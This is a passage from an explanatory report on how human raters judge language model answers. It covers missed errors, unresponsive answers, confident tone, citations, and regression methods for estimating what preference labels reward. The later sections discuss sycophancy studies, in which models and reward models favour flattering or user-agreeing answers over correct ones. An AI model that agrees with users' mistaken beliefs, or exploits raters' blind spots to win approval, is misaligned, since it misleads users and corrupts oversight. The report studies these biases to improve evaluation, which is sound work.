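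The result is surprising because participants also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more. The result may not extend to other true answers. A true answer to a neighbouring question, for example, gives some information, unlike an abstention. Participants also did not need the information for anything, so a false answer had no consequences for them.

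In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed adults at a workplace in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical medical chats that ended in different treatments. One treatment followed clinical guidelines, while the other was a common local practice that doctors advise against, such as antibiotics for a cold. Each person judged three pairs. The researchers compared reactions with and without an explanation.

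In the first group of 100 people, 54% chose the wrong advice at least twice. A second group of 100 saw the right advice with a short note about the local practice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and 85% of them chose the right advice at least twice.

Many people in the first group may therefore have preferred the wrong advice because they did not know it was wrong. But the note also gave reasons and made only the right answer longer. Raghunath and colleagues also recruited the groups in separate phases rather than assigning people to them at random. Some participants did not regard rest as a treatment. One said, "We can take rest by ourselves," and may have found the correct advice unresponsive.

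### An example in log-odds

An invented experiment shows how the two groups can reveal what raters value. The calculation is easier with log-odds than with percentages. If raters choose one answer with probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split in preferences has log-odds of zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so the effects of responsiveness and truth can be added and subtracted.

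Suppose raters choose the responsive answer 90% of the time when both answers are true or both are false. When the answers are equally responsive, they choose the true one 66% of the time without help and 90% of the time when errors are marked.

| Choice | Unaided | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive over unresponsive | 90% (2.20) | 90% (2.20) |
| True over false | 66% (0.66) | 90% (2.20) |
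| Responsive but false over unresponsive but true, if the effects add | 82% (about 1.5) | 50% (0) |

The last row is the first row minus the second. With errors marked, raters split evenly between the false date for the fall of the Wall and the true date of its construction, so responsiveness and truth matter equally to them. Unaided raters choose the false date by more than four to one, which could mislead a developer into thinking they care far more about getting an answer than about whether it is true.

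The 82% figure assumes that each error has a small, steady effect on the unaided raters. But if they notice 40% of errors completely and miss the rest, the unaided group is a mixture. They split evenly when they notice the error and choose the responsive answer 90% of the time when they do not:

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$$

The same values and detection rate therefore predict 74% instead of 82%. A result below 82% in the unaided group would not by itself show that raters combine the two qualities in an unusual way.

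### Testing whether the effects add

To test this properly, researchers can add a third term to the earlier additive score, in which $R$ is 1 for a responsive answer, $T$ is 1 for a true one and both are otherwise 0:

$$\text{score} = aR + bT + cRT$$

Truth is worth $b$ points in an unresponsive answer and $b + c$ in a responsive one. If the effects of truth and responsiveness are additive, $c$ is zero, and raters would prefer the 1989 answer to the 1987 answer by the same margin as the 1961 answer to the 1951 answer. If raters care about truth only when an answer addresses the question, $b$ will be close to zero and $c$ will be positive.

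The equation can also represent Grice's suggestion that other qualities count only if an answer is true. In that case, responsiveness adds nothing to a false answer, so $a$ is zero and $c$ is positive. The marked group tests this more cleanly because missed errors can distort the pattern in the unaided group.

A further check is to compare the predicted choice between 1987 and 1961 with raters' actual choices. If the four scores fit the other five pairs but not this one, people may be judging differently when responsiveness and truth conflict.

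The number of choices needed depends on the question. The figures below assume independent choices, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Comparison | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 82% unaided against 50% marked | About 30 in each group |
| 60% unaided against 50% marked | About 385 in each group |
| Truth winning 90% of responsive pairs but 80% of unresponsive pairs | About 200 of each kind of pair |

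A study that collected 200 choices for each of the six pairs in both groups would have 2,400 choices. It needs more because choices by the same person tend to be similar. If each rater makes $m$ choices with a correlation of $\rho$, the total should rise by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 12 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the study would need about 5,000 choices from 420 raters, or 210 in each group.

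Questions differ too, so using 100 questions is better than asking many people about the same 10. Each rater should see only one pair per question, because someone who has already read that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 will find it easier to reject 1987 later. Researchers can analyse the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effects in log-odds while allowing for differences between raters and questions. Jain and colleagues used this kind of model for their fact-checking data.

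### Factual errors and length

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) crossed factual errors with length. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. The answers were of six kinds: correct, or with one minor factual error, several minor factual errors, several major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers and edited those that did not fit the instructions.

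They then had 377 crowdworkers compare the answers in pairs and gave 200 of the 5,280 comparisons to 20 people with master's degrees, whom they called experts. They used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, a chess rating system with the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
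| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Bad grammar, no factual errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among crowdworkers, a correct answer's rating fell by 121 points when its length was halved, but by only 66 when several major errors were added. Their ratings imply that they would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply 31%.

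Wu and Aji crossed the two features, so we can check whether the effects add. When crowdworkers judged, major errors lowered the scores of long answers by 66 points and those of short answers by 33. When experts judged, the drops were 270 points for long answers and 197 for short ones. Errors may matter less in short answers, but the expert figures come from only about 33 comparisons per kind of answer, so the difference could easily be chance.

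The crowdworkers may have missed the errors or not minded them. To find out which, Wu and Aji repeated the comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Short correct answers were rated 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors 955, a negligible difference. Even when asked directly about accuracy, the crowdworkers apparently could not identify the errors or did not try.

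Length also affected the accuracy ratings. Long correct answers scored 93 points higher than short ones (1056 vs. 963), although neither contained errors. This looks like a halo effect, but some raters may have counted missing detail as inaccuracy.

The design also never set truth against responsiveness, because all the answers addressed their questions. Length is not a good substitute for responsiveness, because a short answer can be complete. Some of the errors were also very strange. One answer recommended 10 cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers penalised such answers very little, which suggests that they were either not paying attention or found the answers funny.

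Wu and Aji had no marked group, but their method would make one easy to add. Their prompts told GPT-4 to list each error separately with a justification, and researchers could check those lists and turn them into labels.

### Vagueness and other altered features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human raters with reward models on answers altered in one respect at a time. They used double rewriting to make answers longer, vaguer, more structured, more flattering or more jargon-heavy. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and used the majority choice.

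People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs with a clear majority, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. People chose the answer with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Reward models therefore cannot replace human raters in an experiment on what people value, even though developers train them on human choices.

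Vagueness is the most relevant feature here because a vague answer can avoid false claims by making few definite ones. The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half of these pairs. In one example, people preferred a detailed explanation of how researchers teach computers to ask clarifying questions, while the reward models gave a higher score to a broad list of topics.

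Three of the researchers made the human judgments on vagueness, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about, which may have influenced their choices. The rewriting instructions also asked for vague answers that touched on many aspects and specific answers that concentrated on one, so a preference for the vague version could be a preference for broad coverage.

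For the other four features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited paid raters online. Their measure of agreement counted a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also choose a tie. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, hardly more than chance would predict. Agreement for vagueness was higher, at 85.7%.

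A hundred pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to resist flattery, the models chose flattering answers 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 22.8 points to a rise of 6.9.

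## Whether raters notice unresponsive and false answers

In an experiment, researchers can mark every false claim before raters choose between answers. Ordinary raters have to find the errors themselves, so their labels depend on what they notice. An unresponsive answer should be easier to spot than a false one, because the rater needs only the question and the answer. But people often don't notice when an answer addresses a related question instead of the one asked.

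### Answers to a different question

Politicians often avoid a question by answering a different one. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice. They showed 333 people a four-minute video of a mock political debate. The second speaker faced a question about universal health care in one version and about illegal drug use in the other, but gave the same answer about health care in both. Afterwards, listeners had to pick the question he had faced from four options.

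After the health care question, 85% picked correctly. After the drugs question, only 45% did, and 40% believed the question had been about health care. The mismatch was easy for readers to see. When 48 other people read the answer and chose the question that fitted it best, 94% chose health care.

Rogers and Norton suspected that listeners were too busy deciding whether they liked the speaker, so they varied the instructions. Among people who heard the drugs question, 39% of those given no particular goal remembered it. Of those told to notice how they felt about the speakers, only 25% remembered it, which is no better than guessing. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it.

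Two more experiments also asked listeners how much they liked and trusted the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed. Rogers and Norton averaged these ratings into one score from 1 to 6.

| Experiment | Question, followed by an answer about health care | Remembered the question | Rating of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 243 people | Health care | 82% | 3.46 |
| | Illegal drugs | 54% | 3.28 |
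| | War on Terror | 70% | 2.75 |
| Video, 275 people | Health care | 84% | 3.31 |
| | Illegal drugs | 67% | 3.24 |
| | Health care, with pauses and "um"s | 84% | 2.78 |

Listeners noticed more often that the speaker's remarks about health care didn't answer the question when it was about the War on Terror, a more distant topic than drugs, and they liked him less. They did not rate him significantly lower for answering the drugs question with remarks about health care. They rated him lower when he hesitantly answered the question he was asked than when he smoothly answered a different one.

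Failing to notice is only part of the explanation. In the audio experiment, people who remembered the drugs question rated the speaker about as highly as people who did not. Some may have guessed the question correctly, and others may have thought health care was a reasonable topic for an answer about drugs. However, people who remembered the War on Terror question gave clearly lower ratings than those who did not.

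In these experiments, Rogers and Norton tested whether listeners remembered the question but did not ask them directly whether the speaker had answered it. A listener might notice a dodge and then forget the question's exact topic. Still, a listener who believes the question was about health care has no reason to think the speaker avoided it.

The simplest and most effective remedy was to display the question on the screen while the speaker answered. When Rogers and Norton did this in a fourth experiment, with 288 people, the share who later remembered the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%.

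Raters usually have the prompt on the screen alongside the model answers, which should help them if they look at it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text in 1,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset to find out what raters read. Participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of the 300 participants judged 10 comparisons, so every comparison had three raters.

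Participants went back to the prompt after moving on to an answer in 26.1% of comparisons, so in roughly three quarters they relied on their memory of it. That may be enough for a one-line question, but the prompts averaged 84 words, and some contained several turns of conversation. Participants reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of comparisons and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Some complained that the mouse slowed them down, so raters reading ordinary text might reread more.

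Participants did not always finish the answers. They skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter on average. Some skipping is normal, because readers pass over words such as "the". But most of the skipped words were near the end, so participants were more likely to miss an error in the last sentence than one in the first. They could also miss a correction at the end.

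### Questions with a false premise

People can also overlook a problem in the question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) credits the first experiments to Erickson and Mattson, who published them in 1981.

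Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. Participants who knew the relevant facts still answered questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" 52.3% of the time. When they instead judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true, which is closer to what a rater does, the error rate fell to 26.5%. The error disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses, much as Rogers and Norton's listeners more readily noticed an unresponsive answer when the question was about terrorism.

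One possible explanation is that people notice the mistake but, out of politeness, answer the question they think the speaker meant, as Grice's Cooperative Principle would encourage them to do. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to take the questions literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people normally notice the mistake and then decide to overlook it, ignoring it should take an extra step. But participants who had to ignore mistakes found the task easier. This suggests that people often compare only part of a question with what they know, and miss the mistake because Moses is similar enough to Noah.

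Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether the Moses illusion persists when the right response is always an option. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a false premise. Every question had "can't say" as an option, and the instructions explained when to use it. Students still answered 49% of the false-premise questions as if the premise were true, and chose "can't say" for 39%. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the ordinary questions, so choosing it didn't always mean they had noticed a false premise.

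Ignorance may explain part of the 49%. When Speckmann and Unkelbach asked another group for the underlying facts, such as who took the animals onto the Ark, 69.7% of the answers were correct. In later experiments, they paid people for right answers and charged them for wrong ones. These incentives reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort does not seem to be the main cause.

A rater comparing two answers has an advantage over these participants when one answer corrects the mistake, for example when one is "two" and the other is "It was Noah". If both are "two", nothing alerts the rater to the mistake, and the label will reflect some other difference between the answers. A correction also helps less when the rater does not know the fact in question. Most people can confirm from memory that Noah built the Ark, but fewer can confirm that power plants do not store current.

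Such mistakes may be harder to notice when the text is easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, printed questions in a clear or difficult font, and people gave fewer wrong answers to the Moses question when the font was difficult. Polished model answers are also very easy to read, but the study varied the font, not the writing style.

### Irrelevant answers that seem less true

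Even when raters notice that an answer is irrelevant, they may judge its truth less accurately. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this in a study of 900 outputs from four language models and some human writers, produced in response to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of 10 types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, stating something false and misrepresenting the request. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. Because the groups were separate, the list of errors could not influence the overall scores.

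Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the 10 types had an effect. Refusal had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The four types with no effect were also the rarest, each appearing in less than 1% of outputs.

Overall scores therefore depended much more on whether the model attempted the task than on whether its facts were right. The second group may not have minded the factual errors, or may not have noticed them. Refusals probably affected scores more partly because they are obvious. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

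As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an output with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time. They can evidently recognise an answer to an unrelated request, which is easier than noticing that an answer addresses a slightly different question.

But crowdworkers also marked the misplaced outputs as less factual. The instructions had told them not to, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant response, which should still pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that first impressions caused this. If so, it was a halo effect, in which an answer's responsiveness influenced judgments of its truth.

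Raters may instead have called the misplaced outputs false because they took them to be about the subject of the prompt. If a description of a kettle appears under a request for a description of a lamp, a rater who takes "It holds two litres" to be about the lamp could reasonably call it false. However, crowdworkers also marked the misplaced outputs as more likely to contradict themselves. A halo effect explains this result better, because whether a text contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt above it.

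This kind of halo effect would make some preference labels misleading. If an answer seems less accurate because it is irrelevant, a rater who prefers "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1987" to "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961" may not realise they are choosing a false answer over a true one, so their choice may not show that they value responsiveness more than truth.

### Errors in confident answers

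Hosking and colleagues next examined whether an answer's tone affects the errors people find. They told models to respond cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected a fifth set of outputs without any such instruction. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs without seeing these instructions.

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

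| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, although the researchers found the fewest there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found errors at about 11 times the crowdworkers' rate.

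The researchers' percentages come from at most about 60 outputs per style, so the differences between them are uncertain. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The table cannot give an exact detection rate, because the crowdworkers may have flagged some true claims. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is large in every row except the one for cautious answers.

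A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each output was, and the more assertive outputs had fewer marked errors whether or not the model had received an instruction about tone. Complexity made much less difference. Crowdworkers reported similar error rates for simple and complex language, which gives little support to the idea that simple wording hides mistakes.

Assertive answers also had higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this does not show which caused the other. Raters may like a confident tone, or good answers may sound more confident.

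These results strengthen the earlier suspicion that raters who miss an error tend to prefer the more confident answer instead of choosing at random. Adding raters would not correct this bias, because most of them would share it.

### Errors that programmers can test

Crowdworkers often lack the knowledge to check an answer, but programmers can test code by running it. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Of its answers, 52% contained incorrect information.

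They then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones that had the same formatting. Participants did not know which was which. They could search the web and test the code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant judged about five questions in 20 minutes, for a total of 56 pairs.

The programmers failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. All of them tested at least some code, but they often missed errors that would have taken a long time to check, such as those that required reading lengthy documentation. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic did not miss significantly fewer errors.

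Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (62.5%) incorrectly, so participants who ignored correctness would have picked an incorrect answer about that often when they chose ChatGPT. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 62.5% and 77% could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that participants were drawn to errors.

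Ten of the 12 programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and on average the group rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Yet they sometimes preferred a wrong answer, even though they had the tools to test it.

The study's definition of "incorrect" also covers some failures of responsiveness. In the full set of 517 answers, 54% of the incorrect ones contained what Kabir and colleagues called conceptual errors, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question. For example, one person asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other parts of a program can use, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation, a related idea. Factual errors, such as links that did not exist, appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, including some that also had conceptual errors. The 39% miss rate combines both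 kinds of error, so it is unclear which kind programmers overlooked more often.

Later models make fewer programming errors than GPT-3.5, so the 52% error rate is out of date. The rate at which raters miss errors may not have fallen as much, because as obvious errors become rarer, a larger share of those that remain may be hard to find.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also make them feel they don't need to. Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, provides some evidence about this. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes there between March and May 2025.

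For about 800 of the conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split each answer into claims and read the web pages cited for them. The model labelled each citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model of users' votes.

The coefficient for supporting citations was 0.285, and the coefficient for irrelevant ones was 0.273. The model uses standardised differences between the two answers in a pair. If the answers are otherwise equal, being ahead by one unit gives

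$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.285}} \approx 57.1\% \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.273}} \approx 56.8\%$$

An answer with more irrelevant citations had almost the same advantage as one with more supporting citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are only correlations. An answer that draws on more research might contain more citations of both kinds, and users might prefer it for its content without looking at the citations. Adding or removing citations while keeping the text the same would be a better test, but the researchers did not do this.

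Some of the irrelevant citations were also not obviously wrong. They led to loosely related pages, or to pages from which the model had drawn a conclusion that went slightly beyond the text. A user could click on such a link, see the right topic and reasonably assume that the page supported the claim. The claim might even be true despite the poor citation.

Nevertheless, there is no evidence in the votes that users distinguished good citations from irrelevant ones. A developer who wants citations to make answers more truthful would need to check that the citations support the claims, rather than rely on users to penalise those that don't.

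### What helps raters find errors

Using experts is the most obvious remedy. When Hosking and colleagues themselves checked answers produced with no instruction about tone, they found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. Wu and Aji's experts also penalised errors that their crowdworkers mostly did not. In both studies, though, the experts may have taken more care as well as knowing more. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which expertise reduced the Moses illusion, but among Kabir and colleagues' 12 programmers, familiarity with the topic made no significant difference.

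Experts' explanations can also show what they look for. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues asked crowdworkers and subject experts to rate long answers and justify their ratings. Hosking and colleagues used the factors in those justifications as a starting point for their 10 types of error. But they warn that people's explanations are unlikely to reveal all their biases. A rater who trusts an answer because it sounds confident may sincerely call it accurate.

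More time should help when checking is slow, but the time raters spend is a poor guide to the quality of their judgments. In de Langis and colleagues' study, raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). Difficult pairs of answers probably caused both the slow reading and the disagreement. Rereading an answer was associated with higher agreement, but going back and forth between the two answers was associated with lower agreement, perhaps because those raters could not decide. None of these comparisons shows what would happen if the same raters had more time.

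Asking raters about errors directly can make the errors count for more in their overall scores. Hosking and colleagues had their error-checkers also give an overall score after marking the errors. For almost every type of error, these scores matched the marked errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. The checkers may have noticed more errors, or may have wanted their overall scores to be consistent with the errors they had marked.

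Web access alone does not ensure that raters notice false answers. The crowdworkers who found so few factual errors had instructions to use Google or Wikipedia, and Kabir and colleagues' programmers missed errors even though they could search. Jain and colleagues also let their raters search. In the first round, unaided raters judged 1,918 sentences with 75.1% accuracy, but that figure includes true sentences they correctly accepted, so it is not the share of false sentences they caught.

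Combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then looked for sentences where people might still do better than the AI fact-checker. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

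They also tested nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Some raters saw only the AI's search results, some also saw quotations it had selected as evidence, and others saw its reasoning or its verdict. Showing a verdict helped most when the AI was right but could mislead raters when it was wrong.

| Help given to raters | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
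|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Search results combined with quotations were the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference, so selecting the relevant passages seems to have helped. Showing raters one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it did not help either.

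When raters with search results and quotations judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the aided raters could have taken part in the earlier experiments, and practice improves accuracy. In a later round with the same division of work, overall accuracy reached 90.3% with more experienced raters who had no help.

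By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A developer who adds AI help to a rating task therefore needs to keep comparing aided and unaided raters, because help that improves the first labels may make later ones worse.

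## Estimating what existing preference labels reward

Developers already have millions of preference labels, most of them from raters who saw neither marked errors nor carefully matched answers. Researchers can still estimate what these labels reward by recording features of the answers and testing which features predict the raters' choices. Hosking and colleagues' weights for types of error, and the Search Arena coefficients for citations, came from regressions of this kind. The calculation is straightforward, but the accuracy of the estimated weight on truth depends on how well the truthfulness of the answers was measured.

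### From answers to weights

The method extends the Bradley–Terry model. Instead of giving each answer a single unexplained score, the researcher writes the score as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. There are four steps:

1. Describe each answer by its features, such as whether it addresses the question, whether it is true and how long it is.
2. Subtract the features of one answer from those of the other.
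3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the raters' choices from these differences.
4. Convert the weights into win rates.

With only responsiveness and truth as features, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\Delta R + b\,\Delta T)}}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is 1 if only A is responsive, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both or neither are. $\Delta T$ is defined the same way for truth. Anything the two answers share cancels out of the formula, so we cannot estimate a preference for truth from a dataset whose pairs never differ in truth.

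The weights are log-odds, as in the invented experiment with marked errors, so a weight of 0.41 for truth means the true answer should win 60% of pairs that differ only in truth. In real datasets, most pairs differ in several ways, so the regression has to estimate all the weights together.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built a reward model this way in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 score answers from HH-RLHF on 13 features, then rescaled each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one so the weights would be comparable. The largest weights were for helpfulness (0.246), having enough detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). A weight of 0.187 means an answer one standard deviation higher on factuality, and otherwise equal, should win 54.7% of the time.

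### When features go together

Imagine raters who ignore truth and choose the longer answer 70% of the time. They see 100 pairs that each contain a true answer and a false one, and the true answer is longer in 80 of them. The number of times they choose the true answer is

$$0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20 = 62$$

A regression with truth as its only feature would give it a weight of 0.49, even though the raters paid no attention to it.

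Adding length to the regression solves the problem here. In the 80 pairs where the true answer is longer, the weights for truth and length must add up to 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% win rate. In the other 20, the truth weight minus the length weight must equal −0.85. The only weights that fit both are zero for truth and 0.85 for length.

This result depends entirely on the 20 pairs in which the true answer is shorter. If there were only two such pairs and the raters happened to split on them, the regression would give truth and length equal weights of about 0.42.

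Responsiveness and truthfulness can be correlated in the same way. Stronger models tend to do better on both, so few pairs may contain one answer that is more responsive and another that is more truthful.

Adding features can also hide a real effect. Go and colleagues' regression included helpfulness, so its factuality weight measures how much factuality matters between equally helpful answers. If raters consider false answers unhelpful, some of the value they place on truth will show up in the helpfulness weight instead.

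### When a language model scores truth

Checking the facts in thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model which answer is more truthful. The effect of its mistakes depends on whether raters make the same ones. In both of these invented cases, the model identifies the true answer in 75% of pairs:

| | Model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' choices | Model and raters believe the same false answers |
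|---|---|---|
| True answer wins | 80% | 70% |
| Answer the model marks as true wins | 65% | 90% |
| Correct weight for truth | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Estimated weight for truth | 0.62 | 2.20 |

When the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, they obscure the link between truthfulness and the raters' choices, and the estimated weight on truthfulness is less than half the correct one. When they share mistakes, the raters choose whichever answer seems true to them 90% of the time, and in a quarter of the pairs the false answer seems true to both the raters and the model. The estimated weight is then more than twice the correct one, because the model's scores measure perceived rather than actual truthfulness.

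Examples from Go and colleagues suggest how this could happen. GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score of 0.278 to an answer that attributed the *Mona Lisa* to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. It gave −0.569 to "Robots", a one-word reply about what someone can create with the programming language Java. GPT-3.5 may have scored the answer about the invented painter higher because it was longer and more detailed, and a person might do the same.

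The weights also depend on which model scores the features. When Go and colleagues used a smaller model, Flan-T5, to score the same features, the largest weight (0.420) was on whether the answer considered the context. That feature was not among the top three when GPT-3.5 was the scorer.

### Truth and agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this kind of regression to study sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users who are wrong. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, picking one answer or calling a tie for each. Among other things, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, meaning "objectively correct", and which was more relevant to the user's query.

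The regression started from the assumption that every weight was probably close to zero, so a feature received a large weight only if the data consistently supported it. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72% correctly. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate weights, because when two features usually occur together, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the predictions.

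Truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs both had positive weights. If a user says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987, the truthfulness weight favours an answer that corrects the date, while the agreement weight favours one that accepts it. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points (from 50% to 56%, a weight of about 0.24).

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out each time, and then with one feature removed at a time. Agreement with the user was always among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

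Sharma and colleagues also ran into correlated features. GPT-4 had judged separately whether an answer agreed with beliefs the user stated and with beliefs the user implied. The researchers could not reliably estimate a separate weight for each feature, so they reported the combined effect.

The weight for relevance may understate how much raters reward responsiveness. The definition of an informative answer mentioned relevant information, and the definition of a concise one mentioned staying on topic. An answer that addressed the question well could therefore score higher on relevance, informativeness and concision.

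The weight for truthfulness depends on GPT-4's labels. Sharma and colleagues checked these labels by hand and found similar results with Claude 2, but two language models can label the same false claim as true.

They next tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict, using 266 common misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

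- a bare correction
- a helpful correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user and argued for the misconception

To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 had rated each one to be true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was in the easiest group, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was in the hardest.

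Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic reply with the helpful correction, without using the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less often on the harder misconceptions. Both replies addressed the user's claim and gave reasons, so responsiveness probably had little effect on these choices.

As with glaring and subtle errors, the decline on harder items could mean that people missed more errors or that they minded them less. The easiest group included claims such as "climate change is a hoax", which people may reject more strongly because they seem more harmful. The crowdworkers were also judging replies to someone else's mistake, and a user who believes the misconception might find agreement more appealing.

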